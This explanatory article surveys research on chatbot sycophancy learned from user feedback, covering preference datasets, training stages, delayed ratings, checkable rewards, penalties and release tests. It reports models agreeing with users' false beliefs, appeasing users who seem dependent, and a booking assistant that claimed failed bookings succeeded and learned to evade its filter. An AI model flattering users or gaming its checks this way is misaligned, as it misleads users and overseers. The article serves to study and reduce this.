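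Anthropic's own preference model performed better than these experiments might suggest. *Who's in Charge?* tested it with 360 requests written to invite harmful answers of the kind found in the logs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each request 32 times, and the preference model, which was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best. Selecting answers this way neither raised nor lowered the rate of harmful ones by much. Training on broader criteria seems to have partly offset the pull of user approval, much as OpenAI says its primary reward did before the GPT-4o update.

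### Evidence that reactions reward honesty

The strongest evidence against a general preference for appeasement comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. If the tenant had said the notice period was three months, "Yes" would have been the right answer. They therefore graded how much each answer agreed with the user, and separately labeled whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table covers three datasets of human choices between answers. The gap is the percentage of cases in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

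| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or personal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Chosen and rejected answers were most often equally agreeable, and part of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, while visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred the more agreeable one. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to organic feedback, since people there judge answers to their own requests. This difference fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture,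 but the datasets differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the data.

Other research suggests appeasement starts before any training on preferences. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 open models at different stages of training. Pretrained models already shifted toward a wrong answer when the prompt contained someone's claim that it was right, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected afterward with a message such as "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained version.

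This second behavior matters more for learning from complaints, since the objection is a typical follow-up message. When the objection also named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up answers they had strongly favored about as often as ones they had barely favored. The results don't show which part of the further training caused this, or whether users' reactions contributed.

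Complaints can also push a model toward better answers. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In WildReward's hardest benchmark tests, users' complaints seem to have taught a reward model to give lower scores to long, wrong answers. Specific complaints are also hard to prevent by flattery. If a user wants one paragraph, praise won't stop them from objecting to a list, so the model has to write the paragraph. A model rewarded for the user's mood can more easily earn the reward without doing the task. Similarly, Pang and colleagues found that choosing replies that keep users talking made controversial replies more common in casual chat.

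*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes a broader argument for learning from what people reject. It argues that asking which of two answers is better forces people to reduce complicated preferences to one choice. That choice still reflects agreement with the user, because agreement is easy to notice and goes along with apparent quality. On this view, collecting more preferences doesn't help, because the problem is the kind of data. Community Alignment complicates the argument because it also contains positive preferences but shows almost no overall gap, so the people who choose and the questions they answer evidently matter too.

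Training on a mistaken complaint, such as the tenant's objection to the correct notice period, also teaches the model to appease. Complaints are most reliable when they concern things the user can see or knows first-hand, such as the format of an answer or a misunderstood request. Complaints about facts need to be checked independently.

### Asking later and checking the result

One remedy is to ask users to rate answers after they have had time to discover mistakes. In the example, suppose 10% of tenants check the lease at once, and half know the real notice period a month later. Approval of the false answer then falls from 77.5% to 47.5%, so the correction, at 75%, is now rated higher. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but its announcement doesn't explain how it would measure this.

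Fewer people will reply to a late request for a rating, and those who do may not remember which answer caused the trouble. The Claude study suggests that late ratings would work better for regretted messages than for false beliefs, because many people who adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended. Someone who left a friendship on a chatbot's advice may also never hear the friend's side.

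Developers can reward the result and ignore the user's reaction when the result can be checked. A booking system records whether its tool failed, so the developer can penalize a claim that a failed booking succeeded. A program can run code or compare a number with the correct one, and a reviewer can compare an answer about the notice period with the lease. If such a reward still favors a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues regard this as a fault in how the check was specified, which a developer can find and fix. Advice about a quarrel, the subject of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, has no comparable check.

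Developers can train a chatbot on a language model's judgment instead of users' approval, but the model's grading instructions may also reward appeasement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" users' views, and those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users even on facts. The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of rules, and another on rules for the opposite quality. Models trained on the rules for desirable qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rules. The effect is modest, and the researchers had searched for qualities likely to produce it. For 20 randomly chosen qualities, the difference went in either direction. A developer who uses a language model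 to estimate satisfaction should therefore check whether its rules treat agreement as a sign of quality.

### Treating complaints as leads

Developers can also use complaints to find faults without rewarding the model for avoiding complaints. If several tenants object to answers about notice periods, a reviewer can check those answers against the leases, write correct ones where needed and add the questions to a test set. A mistaken objection then takes up the reviewer's time but doesn't teach the model anything false. The training also doesn't reward the model for hiding a fault, because it doesn't depend on the user's reaction.

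This is safer than the filter that Williams and colleagues tried, which removed harmful conversations but still rewarded the model for pleasing users in the rest. It is also slower and more expensive, and developers would still need to sample answers that drew no complaint.

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that developers can add if they want to keep a reward based on preferences. When the user's belief is false, training subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for agreeing, just enough to stop agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. In the example with few tenants checking, the penalty is the gap between the two approval rates, 0.775 − 0.63 = 0.145. The model still agrees 20% of the time, as it did at first, so the penalty doesn't remove appeasement that was already there.

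It also requires a detector that identifies answers that endorse a false belief, including by emphasis or omission. Training against an imperfect detector could teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses, as the booking assistant did with its filter. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but didn't train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment in which a simpler penalty reduced appeasement when a reward model chose among several answers.

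Personalization limits the spread of one user's preferences, but it can also increase appeasement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user. When the profile came directly before that user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The profiles described whole personalities, so a note that someone prefers plain prose may have less effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction.

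### Tests that can stop a release

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for appeasement to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' judgment and to add an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. Tests that can block a release keep users' approval from being the deciding evidence, as it was in April 2025, but they don't improve the reward used in training.

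If a test for appeasement counts every agreement as a failure, a model can pass by contradicting users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this by labeling whether each claim deserves agreement before they grade the answer. Their automatic grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples.

Counting how often a model changes its answer can also mislead. Yao and colleagues measure, in log-odds, how strongly a model favors its own answer over the user's and how far the user's claim shifts that preference. Suppose one model favors the right answer by 1 and another by 3, and a user's false claim shifts both by 2 toward the wrong answer. Only the first model changes its answer, although the claim influenced both equally. The second could still give in to a more insistent user.

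The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that general tests can miss a model that appeases only certain people. A developer would need to test requests like those in the training data, and to repeat each false claim with different descriptions of the user and compare the answers. A model that corrects a confident user but agrees with one who seems dependent on it may still have an average score that looks acceptable.
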